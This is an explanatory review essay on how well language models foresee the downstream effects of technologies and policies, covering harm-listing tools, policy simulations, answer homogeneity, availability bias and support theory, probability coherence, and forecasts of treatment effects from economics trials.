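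All these results show what GPT-4 left out in 2024, so they can't settle whether the models of 2025 and 2026 leave the same gaps. Repeating the test on the same 514 descriptions, with ten harms per technology instead of one, would be a good way to find out. Meanwhile, whatever makes a model return to the same few ideas, a user can counter it by supplying a checklist of areas to cover, like Ogburn's 21 areas of life.

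### Reported effects and new ones

Writing a list of consequences requires foresight only for the effects that nobody has reported yet. Finding effects that somebody has already reported is retrieval, and a reader can check those by opening the source.

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that only retrieves existing accounts of undesirable consequences. The tool collects articles from four technology magazines and uses GPT-3.5 to pick out and summarise those that discuss such consequences. It kept 2,616 of 42,405 articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality.

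Nine computer scientists then listed the undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on. They first used only memory, then searched the web, and finally used BLIP. A consequence counted if the person hadn't already listed it and two of the researchers judged it real or at least reasonable.

Participants listed an average of 6.1 consequences from memory, then added 3.9 with a web search and 7.0 with BLIP. That is a good result for BLIP, because they had already listed the obvious ideas before using it. But they also spent the most time on BLIP, and they still listed new items fastest from memory, at about 0.8 a minute, compared with 0.7 with BLIP and 0.5 with the search. Nobody used another tool, such as an ordinary chatbot, in place of BLIP in the third stage, so we can't tell how much BLIP's articles themselves helped.

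In a second study, six doctoral students looked for consequences relevant to their own projects. They bookmarked 7.7 articles on average in about 13 minutes, and three said they would use BLIP for future projects.

Models sometimes invent consequences even when summarizing articles. Pang and colleagues compared 50 of the summaries with the original articles and found 42 accurate. In one article, a journalist mentioned that Google's translation software might mistranslate people with strong accents, but GPT-3.5 wrote in its summary that we would talk to our devices more than to each other. The researchers checked only whether each summary matched its article. Journalists write about fears as well as events, and nobody separated the consequences that had happened from those that were only feared.

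Retrieval works best for technologies that resemble older ones. A planner in 1908 with a tool like BLIP could have found reports of houses spreading along tram lines, and might have guessed that cars would have a similar effect. The planner would have found much less about parking.

In *ExploreGen*, also from 2024, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues tried to go beyond what researchers had already written about. They had GPT-4 list uses of facial recognition across 46 areas of life, such as education and border control. The list included each use's purpose, who would run the system, whose faces it would analyse, and whether the use already existed, was upcoming or was unlikely. They then used a second prompt to have GPT-4 assign each use a risk level under the EU's AI Act.

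GPT-4 listed 138 uses and labelled eight of them unlikely. Herdel and colleagues compared the list with 75 uses they had found in 97 research articles, and it covered 96 percent of those uses. But they matched uses generously, counting "detect fatigue in individuals" as covered because GPT-4 had listed detecting tired drivers.

Twelve AI developers and 13 compliance experts also rated how good the uses were, meaning how realistic, unfamiliar, likely to catch on and likely to change how people live or businesses operate. Most raters accepted all 130 remaining uses as realistic, but they judged that 91 already existed, so most of the list described the present. Still, developers said they rarely came across more than half of the uses in their work.

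The most interesting items are 16 uses, such as identifying illegal loggers, that Herdel and colleagues could not find in any of three million research papers. They think these uses had probably appeared in the news or on social media, and so in GPT-4's training data. If so, listing them was also retrieval rather than foresight.

The compliance experts agreed with 94.5 percent of GPT-4's risk levels, but they had seen its answer and reasons first. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have accepted the answer. Neither the risk levels nor the uses are downstream effects, because a risk level is a legal classification and a use is a form of adoption. Nobody checked the list against later events, though someone could now count how many of the 39 "upcoming" uses have arrived.

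### Rating a rule by rating a story

Policymakers also want to know what a rule would change. Barnett and colleagues used 117 scenarios, set in the United States in 2029, about the 39 harms that GPT-4 could portray. GPT-4 rewrote each scenario as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which includes rules on labelling AI-generated content, had become law there. The researchers recruited 234 people online, and six people read each original and its rewrite. They rated, from 1 to 5, how severe and how plausible the harm was, how many people it could affect, and how specific it was to vulnerable groups.

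With the rule, average severity fell by 0.38 points from 3.66, and the rating for how many people the harm could affect fell by 0.23 from 3.79. The fall in severity was significant for copyright (0.89, the largest) and jobs (0.63), but not for education, security or social cohesion. Readers found the versions with and without the rule almost equally plausible.

These numbers measure reactions to a story into which GPT-4 had already written the rule's effect. In one scenario, a reader called Mary is trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, the label "AI-generated" makes her suspicious, and she looks for articles by human authors. The severity rating drops by two points. GPT-4 could just as easily have written that Mary ignored the label, as many people ignore cookie notices. The rule would then have looked useless, and readers might have found that story equally plausible. Nobody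 compared the ratings with the effects of a real labelling rule.

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) automated this method to compare many combinations of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures, and the 31 for political manipulation alone can form more than two billion combinations.

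A genetic algorithm searches through possible packages of measures. It starts with random packages, combines the ones that score well, makes a few random changes and repeats. To score a package, a model rewrites the stories as if the measures were in force, and OpenAI's o3-mini rates the rewritten stories in place of human readers. The score rises with public support and with reductions in severity and the number of people affected. It falls with cost, which the researchers estimated themselves. Users can change the weight of each part.

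o3-mini was a fairly good substitute for the average reader. On 18 scenarios rated by 109 people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.62 for plausibility. Individual readers in the earlier data had barely agreed with each other, so there is a lot of disagreement behind the average.

The results give some reason to doubt the stories. When packages were judged only on how much they reduced harm, the best had 11 measures on average and cut severity by 1.76 points. When cost counted equally, the best had three measures and cut severity by 1.67 points. A few measures may account for nearly all of the reduction, or the model may write a happy ending whichever measures it is given.

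When cost didn't count, two thirds of the winning packages also included at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically impossible. One such measure required social media companies to label every AI-generated post, even though no one can reliably detect such posts. A story can describe this rule working perfectly without being rated lower for it.

The paper is clear that its ratings reflect "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation", and nobody checked the packages against real outcomes.

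### A check against real bills

Simulations often lack such checks. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people or organisations. In 15 of them, the only validation was someone's judgement that the results seemed plausible.

Le and colleagues did use some real outcomes. They took 99 bills, 38 that had passed and 61 that had failed, from a collection of 1,260 AI policies. They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a model gets right. Guessing scores 0.50.

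The model scored 0.80 when given only the text of a bill. A rule based only on whether the bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86, because very few AI bills pass there (14 of 558 in the researchers' search). The model scored 0.89, slightly better than the rule, when it was also given a list of earlier events.

Even that small lead may come from leakage. The researchers had often learned of the earlier events from articles published after the bill, when writers could already see which events had mattered. When questioned, some of the models also knew facts from after their supposed training cutoffs. A more elaborate system scored 0.96, but it used models trained after 64 percent of the bills.

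Predicting whether a bill will pass is also different from predicting its effects. For effects, the models had to predict which groups a policy would affect and whether each would gain or lose. The answer key came from a researcher's reading of the evidence, expert analyses summarised by Claude Sonnet 4.5, or other automatic labels. A correct answer therefore means that the prediction matched the key, and Le and colleagues note that expert assessments do not measure who actually gained.

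A small fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.62 at identifying which of 12 broad groups, such as model developers, were affected. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The small model beat two much larger models that were only prompted, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, by at least 0.18. This resembles the result from the news reports, but the larger models here also date from 2024. In both studies, the small model may have done better partly because it learned the habits of the people or systems that labelled the examples.

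Predictions were better when one prompt covered all the affected groups than when a separate agent played each group. Having the agents exchange messages in a simulated debate for 20 rounds did not consistently improve the predictions.

A simulation can be convincing and still wrong. In one case, agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other to supply computing power for a federal research programme. A rater would probably have called the partnership very plausible. Both companies did contribute to the programme, but through separate commitments to the government, as did four other firms.

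The agents were also easy to steer. In 121 replays, they took a particular action 5.8 percent of the time without any suggestion, 35.5 percent of the time after another agent argued for it, and 40.5 percent of the time when the prompt merely listed it as an option. The outcome of such a simulation can therefore depend on which options someone mentions.

### When a list doesn't have to be accurate

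The people who build these tools can reasonably reply that a list meant for exploration doesn't have to be accurate. Herdel and colleagues offer theirs as an aid to brainstorming, which is supposed to produce some bad ideas. Reading a false item wastes a little time, but that may do far less harm than missing a real consequence.

Suppose an official needs one day to check each item, and catching a real problem early saves 50 days of later work. An item is worth checking if it has more than a 2 percent chance of being real. Checking a list of 20 items with only one real problem takes 20 days and saves 50, even though 95 percent of the items are wrong.

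This reply holds if somebody checks each item before acting on it, if checking takes little effort, and if the list adds items that people wouldn't have found anyway. The BLIP study is some evidence for the last condition, although nobody tested whether the extra items were important.

The reply fails when a list is used to set priorities. If the official has time for only three of the 20 items, choosing the right three requires a forecast. The same is true of the 2026 policy simulation. Barnett and colleagues describe the winning packages as a starting point for deliberation, but a low-scoring package may never be discussed, so the scores need some relation to real effects.

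Using a model's list also fails if people treat it as complete, a danger that Allaham and Diakopoulos mention. Someone who reads 20 sensible risks of driverless cars may assume the list covers everything important and stop looking for others.

Easy checking is the hardest condition to meet for downstream effects. A company can find out within a week whether a new headset makes people feel sick, but it needs much longer to find out whether the headset will keep people away from cinemas, and whether the restaurants next door will then close.

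## Do models favour effects that are easy to imagine?

Language models probably favour easily imagined effects when they write lists, since their answers to open questions keep returning to a few familiar ideas. There is much less evidence that they also overestimate how likely those effects are. Both would be forms of imaginability bias, the tendency to name an effect, or judge it likely, because it is easy to think of.

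### Judging by what comes to mind

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether five letters, including K, appear more often in the first or the third position of English words. All five are more common in the third position, but most people chose the first for most of the letters, because it is easier to think of words that begin with a letter such as K than words that have it third.

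Imagination can mislead people in the same way memory can. A group of ten people can form 45 different committees of two and 45 of eight, because every committee of two leaves out a group of eight. But two-person committees are easier to picture, and people guessed that there were more of them.

Common things are easier to recall than rare ones, so ease of recall is usually a useful clue to how common something is. It is misleading when something other than frequency brings an example to mind, such as driving past an overturned car.

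In a 1974 article in *Science*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the example of an expedition. People judge its risk by picturing difficulties that it isn't equipped to handle. If they can picture many, the trip looks very dangerous, even if those difficulties are unlikely. If the real dangers are hard to picture, the trip looks safer than it is.

Forecasters of technology can overlook an effect or overrate one because it is easy to picture. Telephone companies failed to foresee that people would use the telephone to chat. Other people overrated the telephone's effect on crime, which they expected it to defeat. Omissions are easier to fix, because one can ask for more ideas. A longer list doesn't correct overrating and may make it worse.

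Tversky and Kahneman also speculated that people imagine futures that are too simple, in which most things stay fixed and few changes interact. They suggested that a chess player thinks of his own plans more easily than his opponent's, and so treats the opponent's strategy as roughly constant. If they are right, downstream effects should be especially hard to imagine, since a second-order effect is usually someone else's response to a first-order one.

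### Support theory

Tversky later developed support theory with Derek Koehler. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, explains its main claim, which is that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the case for it seems. If Ā is the description of the alternative, the judged probability of A is:

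P(A, Ā) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(Ā))

People tend to judge an event more probable when it is described in parts, perhaps because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. This is called the unpacking effect. For example, people give a higher probability to dying from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to dying from "natural causes", though the two are the same. When people judge the parts separately, their probabilities often add up to more than the probability they give the whole, which is called subadditivity.

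Here is an invented example about driverless taxis. A forecaster considers whether bus use in a city will fall by a fifth within ten years. Suppose such a fall could have only four main causes:

| Question | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will bus use fall by a fifth? | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Will it fall by a fifth because of one of these four causes? (all listed) | 6 | 6 | 50% |
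| Mainly because commuters switch to taxis? | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Mainly because parents send children to school by taxi? | 1.5 | 8 | 16% |
| Mainly because older people switch to taxis? | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Mainly because the council cuts routes to save money? | 1.5 | 8 | 16% |

The forecaster learns nothing new about buses between the first two questions, but raises the probability from 40 to 50 percent. The four separate answers add up to 63 percent. These numbers can't all be right, but we can't tell from them which is wrong. The first answer may be too low because the forecaster forgot that councils cut routes.

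Only one of the four causes can be the main one, but most downstream effects can happen together. A model can therefore give 20 effects probabilities that add up to 400 percent without error.

A list of consequences also splits "this technology will change the city a lot" into 20 vivid items, while "nothing much will change" gets one line at most. If support theory applies here, reading the list could raise someone's estimate of social change even if the items are only guesses.

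The unpacking effect isn't universal, however. Hill gave 32 people with experience of planning searches a fictional case of a lost deer hunter. They estimated the probabilities that he was inside and outside the marked search area. Half then considered five sections of the area, and the other half considered five routes out of it. Considering the routes raised the average probability that he was outside the area from 19 to 22 percent, while considering the sections lowered it from 16 to 14 percent. Only 11 of the 32 showed an unpacking effect.

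Even a small bias of this kind can matter. According to Hill, the most common reason for not finding a lost person in reasonable time is that the person left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it. Someone who treats a model's list of effects as complete may similarly miss effects outside it.

### Why a language model might share the bias

A model could show the same pattern without picturing anything. The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

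| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Models produce common text more easily than rare text | Follows from how developers train them, but doesn't fully explain which answers they favour |
| Training a model to be an assistant narrows its answers | Measured, mostly on creative writing |
| People seldom write about slow or diffuse effects | Inferred |
| Models therefore leave such effects out | Inferred |
| Models give the effects they do name too high a probability | Inferred, with mixed results from related tests |

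Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that four open models gave very similar answers to 100 open-ended requests after instruction tuning. Developers often then train a model on people's preferences between answers. This later training made the answers only a little more similar, though many researchers blame it for making answers alike, since raters may reward safe and familiar ones.

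The narrowing seems to start even before instruction tuning. Fortier and colleagues had base models, which have not had this tuning, complete metaphors about time and four other topics. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its metaphors compared time to a river.

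They also tried to teach this model new metaphors during instruction tuning. The model did not learn to compare time to a sandwich from a single example, and needed five to seven copies. But a single example of the metaphor it already favoured raised that metaphor's share to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. If models learn about the effects of technology the way they learn metaphors, a few articles about a neglected effect may not be enough to make a model mention it.

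Frequency in the training text only partly explains which answers a model converges on. In a preliminary check, Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone couldn't predict those answers.

It is plausible that people write less about slow and diffuse effects, but this step of the argument isn't based on any count of what they write. A crash involving a driverless taxi is news the same day. If the taxis raise rents across a city by 1 percent over ten years, journalists have no reason to write about it on any particular day. Historians may cover such effects later, as they did with cars and suburbs, so the bias should be worst for new technologies. Older chatbots tended to name job losses when asked about harms from AI, which fits this argument but could have other explanations.

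### How alike are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79 percent of model-request combinations, the model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

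These scores need a baseline, because two answers to the same request can score as similar even when they express different ideas. A sentence that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted answers into ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8. Some of the apparent sameness therefore comes from the measure, but the same-model pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

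Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, using a model to label what each answer compared time to. Among 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. Other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. One dominant idea with many rare ones fits this pattern better than the two clusters Jiang and colleagues had described, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

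People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that makes the same comparison may only be copying human habits. To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues asked people online for metaphors, but they discarded the replies because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with people's. Volunteers had written about three answers each to 390 prompts in 13 languages, and 23 open-weight models answered the same prompts. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, two from different models 0.750, and two from different people 0.657. Nobody asked one person to answer the same prompt 50 times, so the fairest comparison is between different models and different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting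 every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between the same-model and different-people figures.

This is fairly good evidence that models vary less than people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wenger and Kenett from standard creativity tests. But Davey and colleagues measured the similarity of the wording rather than the ideas, so a shared style may explain part of the gap. They also didn't test the leading commercial models.

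Few of these requests resembled a question about the effects of technology. One asked what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen, but more than half of the collection it came from was creative writing requests. The results still suggest that someone who wants a second opinion on a list of effects would do better to try a different model than to ask the same one again. That could matter a lot if many advisers rely on one model.

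### Asking for less obvious ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be sorted into ideas, though more answers could not be sorted. The effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that could be chance, so it is unclear whether the rewordings added new ideas.

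*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on problems closer to policy and planning, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity at a university. Some prompts followed established creativity methods step by step, while others simply told the model to go beyond obvious answers and include "wild, futuristic, or playful directions".

All the methods produced more novel ideas than the plain prompts, and the short instructions generally did better than the elaborate methods. But the five models produced similar ideas, which leaned strongly towards digital technology. Carichon and colleagues scored the ideas automatically, by how far each idea's text was from a set of ordinary ideas, and nobody judged whether the ideas were useful.

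Asking for unusual effects is a poor way to forecast. In 1908, a request for wild and futuristic effects of the car might have produced flying taxis, but the effect people neglected was parking. A planner would do better to ask for dull effects like parking, slow effects, or effects on people who will never own the technology. *IDEAFix* didn't test requests like these.

### Do models' probabilities add up?

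Ideally, testers would compare a model's probabilities with what happened to see whether it overrates the effects it names. They can more quickly check whether the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. If they aren't, at least one must be wrong, whatever happens later.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran such checks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, including whether cities would ban fossil-fuel vehicles by 2025 and whether a third of new cars would be electric. One check was this identity:

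P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

"A or B" is made up of "A" and "B but not A", so the probabilities of these two parts should add up to the probability of the whole. If the sum of the parts minus the whole is positive, the parts were given too much probability relative to the whole, which is called subadditivity. The models' results deviated from zero in much the same way as people's do, though the larger models deviated less.

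Newer models do better on the best-known test of this kind, which looks for the conjunction fallacy. The fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. A forecaster who commits it could rate a detailed chain of effects as more likely than the first effect alone. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.8 percent of judgments and people did in 58.5 percent. In *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never committed it in English, and the other two did so 5 and 10 percent of the time.

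Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on new character sketches. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking and recording birds, and the models estimate how likely he is to both drive a truck and belong to a birdwatching club. When the models judged a combination like this and its less likely part in separate chats rather than together, the combination's estimated probability rose by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points relative to the part's. This is below the five points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter, but it is still a reason to ask about related effects in one request.

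A model may do well on a famous puzzle because it has seen the puzzle before. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on a famous conjunction question and an edited version of it. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times, possibly because its training data contained the original.

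The five models in *OptimismBench* rarely committed the conjunction fallacy, but they failed 28 to 33 percent of the English checks of whether their probabilities moved in the right direction when the size of a cause changed. The second kind of check matters more for downstream effects, because a forecaster should expect a tenfold increase in travel speed to make more people move house than a doubling would.

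In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) report the most direct test of support theory in a current model. They took 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, so it was subadditive. Qwen3.8-27B was not subadditive, but it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, judged by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Neither model showed the unpacking effect. The items concerned short texts and medical abstracts rather than future events, so models might behave differently when asked about vivid social effects.

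There is less direct evidence about availability bias itself. *CogBias* (2026), a set of bias tests for language models, treats it as a separate category and cites work in which examples in the prompt influenced a model's output too much. This suggests that a model will mention job losses more often if the user gives them as an example. It doesn't show that a model rates an effect as likely because that effect appears often in its training data.

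Coherence alone does little to make a forecast accurate. Suppose a model gives three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120. Subtracting 6.7 points from each makes them coherent by bringing the total to 100, and reduces the sum of their squared errors by 0.013 whichever outcome occurs. But if the third outcome occurs, the sum of squared errors is still 0.89, compared with 0.67 for someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a third.

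### The case for long lists

The best argument against worrying about omission is that a model can quickly write a very long list. The models in *IDEAFix* averaged between 9 and 20 ideas per request, and a user can make as many requests as they like. A person listing a technology's effects from memory will usually run out of ideas much sooner. A user can also ask only for effects that take 20 years to appear.

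Prompting the model repeatedly also helps, but only if its answers have some chance of including the neglected effect. An effect that appears in 2 percent of answers has about an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten independent answers, and about an 87 percent chance in 100. The rare metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues found suggest that repeated prompting can often turn up unusual ideas.

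Models may therefore omit effects mostly in their default answers, and careful users can reduce these omissions. But users still need a forecast to choose among hundreds of effects. If the model overrates effects that are easy to imagine, it will put the familiar ones back at the top when asked to rank the list.

### Separating breadth from foresight

An experiment could test separately whether forecasters can name many effects and whether they can tell which will happen. Several models and a panel of people would each list the effects of a recent change, before anyone knew the results. The organisers would combine the lists and rewrite every item to a similar length and level of detail, so that a fuller description could not make an effect seem more likely. They would also add plausible effects that nobody had named. Every forecaster would then give a probability for each item, without knowing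 who had suggested it.

People in a separate group would each write a short list of effects, and an effect that 40 out of 50 people named would count as easy to imagine. This group must not include any of the forecasters, because writing an effect down could make it seem more likely.

Breadth would be the share of actual effects that a forecaster had named unprompted. Foresight would be the forecaster's Brier score on the combined list, including effects that other people named. To test for imaginability bias, the organisers would compare the probabilities a model gave to easily imagined and hard-to-imagine effects that turned out to be equally common. The effects need to be equally common because easily imagined effects may really happen more often, which would justify giving them higher probabilities.

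Suppose the list contains 100 easy effects and 100 hard ones, and 30 of each happen. A biased model gives every easy effect 50 percent and every hard one 10 percent. Its average probability is 30 percent, which matches the share of effects that happen. But its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.21 a forecaster would get by giving every effect 30 percent.

The organisers could test unpacking in the same experiment by showing some forecasters a whole effect, such as "bus use will fall by a fifth", and showing others its possible causes. Once the results are in, a new team should also look for effects that nobody named, since these may be the hardest to imagine. A small version of the experiment could use changes whose results arrive within months, like the rule changes on Weibo, but it would miss the slowest effects.

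If a model named few of the effects that are hard to imagine but gave them sensible probabilities when people suggested them, it would be most useful for judging lists that people had written. If it named nearly all the effects but gave the easily imagined ones too high a probability, planners could use its list and get the probabilities from someone else.

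## Can models predict what an intervention will do?

Recent language models can predict the results of economics experiments fairly well when they read the researchers' plans and forecast the effect directly. They have been much less reliable when they play the participants one by one. Researchers can check both methods against randomised trials, but the policy simulations that readers rated were never checked this way.

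In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets an intervention, such as a cash payment for being vaccinated. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the later difference between them estimates the effect of the payment, known as the treatment effect. A good trial can therefore supply the correct answer for one link in a chain of effects.

### Predicting a difference

Most forecasting research is about what the world will look like. David Rhys Bernard calls this "state" forecasting in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a Manifund funding proposal for a PhD project. An "impact" forecast instead predicts the difference between what happens if someone acts and what happens if they don't.

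A forecaster can be good at predicting an outcome but bad at predicting how an intervention will change it, or the reverse. Suppose 40 percent of a city's commuters take the bus, and free passes would raise that to 45 percent. One forecaster predicts 40 percent with or without the passes, which is nearly right about bus use but misses the effect. Another predicts 60 percent without passes and 65 percent with them, which is 20 points too high in both cases but gets the 5-point effect right.

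For commuters with passes, the first forecaster's Brier score would be 0.0025 worse than the best possible, and the second's would be 0.04 worse. A city deciding whether to pay for the passes should still prefer the second forecaster.

### Forecasts from trial plans

Economists often register the design of a trial publicly before they have results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models these designs and asked them to predict the effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all with results first released in 2026. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models couldn't search the web, and Vivalt tested each one only on results released after its reported knowledge cutoff.

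Vivalt made effects on different outcomes comparable by converting them to standard deviations, which measure how much people differ on an outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people have, 0.1 standard deviations is 5 percentage points.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. Predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 and an average error of 0.122. Astra's average squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

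Part of the remaining error comes from the trials, because a trial with few participants measures its effect imprecisely. Vivalt could subtract this noise for 538 of the questions, and on those Astra's squared error was 62 percent lower than that of a forecast of no effect.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors.

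Leakage probably doesn't explain these results. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model predicted best. Every model still beat the average of the other papers' effects, which would be unlikely if a few leaked papers had produced the good scores.

Selection is a bigger concern, because only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions produced from the plans made it into the main sample. Most of the others had no clearly matching result in the finished paper. The questions that were kept come from well-documented studies that largely reported what they had planned to, and these may be easier to predict. Forecasts did tend to be better for longer plans. The sample is also effectively smaller than its 862 questions, because effects within a paper are related and a few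 papers account for much of the squared error.

### How well do people predict effects?

No human forecasters answered Vivalt's questions, so we don't know whether experts would have done better than Astra. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 human forecasts on similar tasks, covering 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite informative. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

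GPT-4, an older model, has matched people at predicting the results of experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the 469 actual effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In 15 "megastudies", which each compare many interventions, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled experts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a single large experiment and found that it matched 119 experts, with a correlation of 0.89 against their 0.87.

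But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effect sizes are right. If a model doubles every predicted effect, the correlation stays the same. GPT-4 did roughly that in the survey experiments, according to a commentary by Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

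### Realistic answers, wrong effects

To simulate a trial, researchers describe each participant to a model and ask how that person would respond with or without the intervention. They then compare the simulated groups as if the answers came from people. When no real trial exists for comparison, they usually check whether the answers resemble those of real people.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this check works. It used a climate experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention asked people to write a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and work on a task that planted up to eight trees, each scored from 0 to 100.

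The three language models' answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points per person. Two ordinary statistical models fitted to human answers did about as well, at 23 and 24 points. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the statistical models' errors of 4.3 and 4.4 points.

Even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have missed the measured ones, because each of the 12 groups had only about 80 people in each of the 62 countries. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would make the measured effects differ from the true ones by nearly 4 points on average. Most of the statistical models' error may therefore be noise, so the language models' disadvantage could be larger than the twofold difference suggests.

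Making a model's answers more realistic often made its predictions of an intervention's effects less accurate. Li and Ji picked the most realistic prompting method using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without trial results would have to. The method they picked, which showed the model answers from six similar people, increased the error in the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the predicted effects was only 0.10.

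The models were worst at predicting what people did. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated weakly with planting trees (0.11). In one model's simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model first reasoned about each person's values. The model seems to have greatly overestimated how consistently people act on their beliefs. This matters for predicting downstream effects, which depend on what people do after a change as well as what they think of it.

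Li and Ji used small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones might simulate people better.

### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small pilot from a trial could correct a simulation of that trial, using two trials that had promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, one group was offered 200 kronor (about $24), and others received nudges such as an information quiz. In Ghana, villagers watched videos with a health message or an offer of about $3 or $10. Official records showed who had been vaccinated.

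The researchers trained four open models either on other vaccination studies and surveys or on a fifth of the participants or villages from the trial. They then tested the models on people from the rest of the trial. The table shows the typical error as a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Forecast, in percentage points | Effect of the Swedish payment | Typical error, Sweden | Typical error, Ghana |
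|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on other studies | −5 to 45 | 8.0 to 19.1 | 1.1 to 22.1 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimate, with no language model | 2.6 | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any treatment | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Actual result | 4.7 | | |

The models trained on the pilot look much better than the others, but in Sweden none of them beat a forecast of no effect. They had mostly copied the pilot's results, including the random errors. In Ghana, they had learned which villages in the pilot had high vaccination rates, but this did little to help predict what would happen in other villages.

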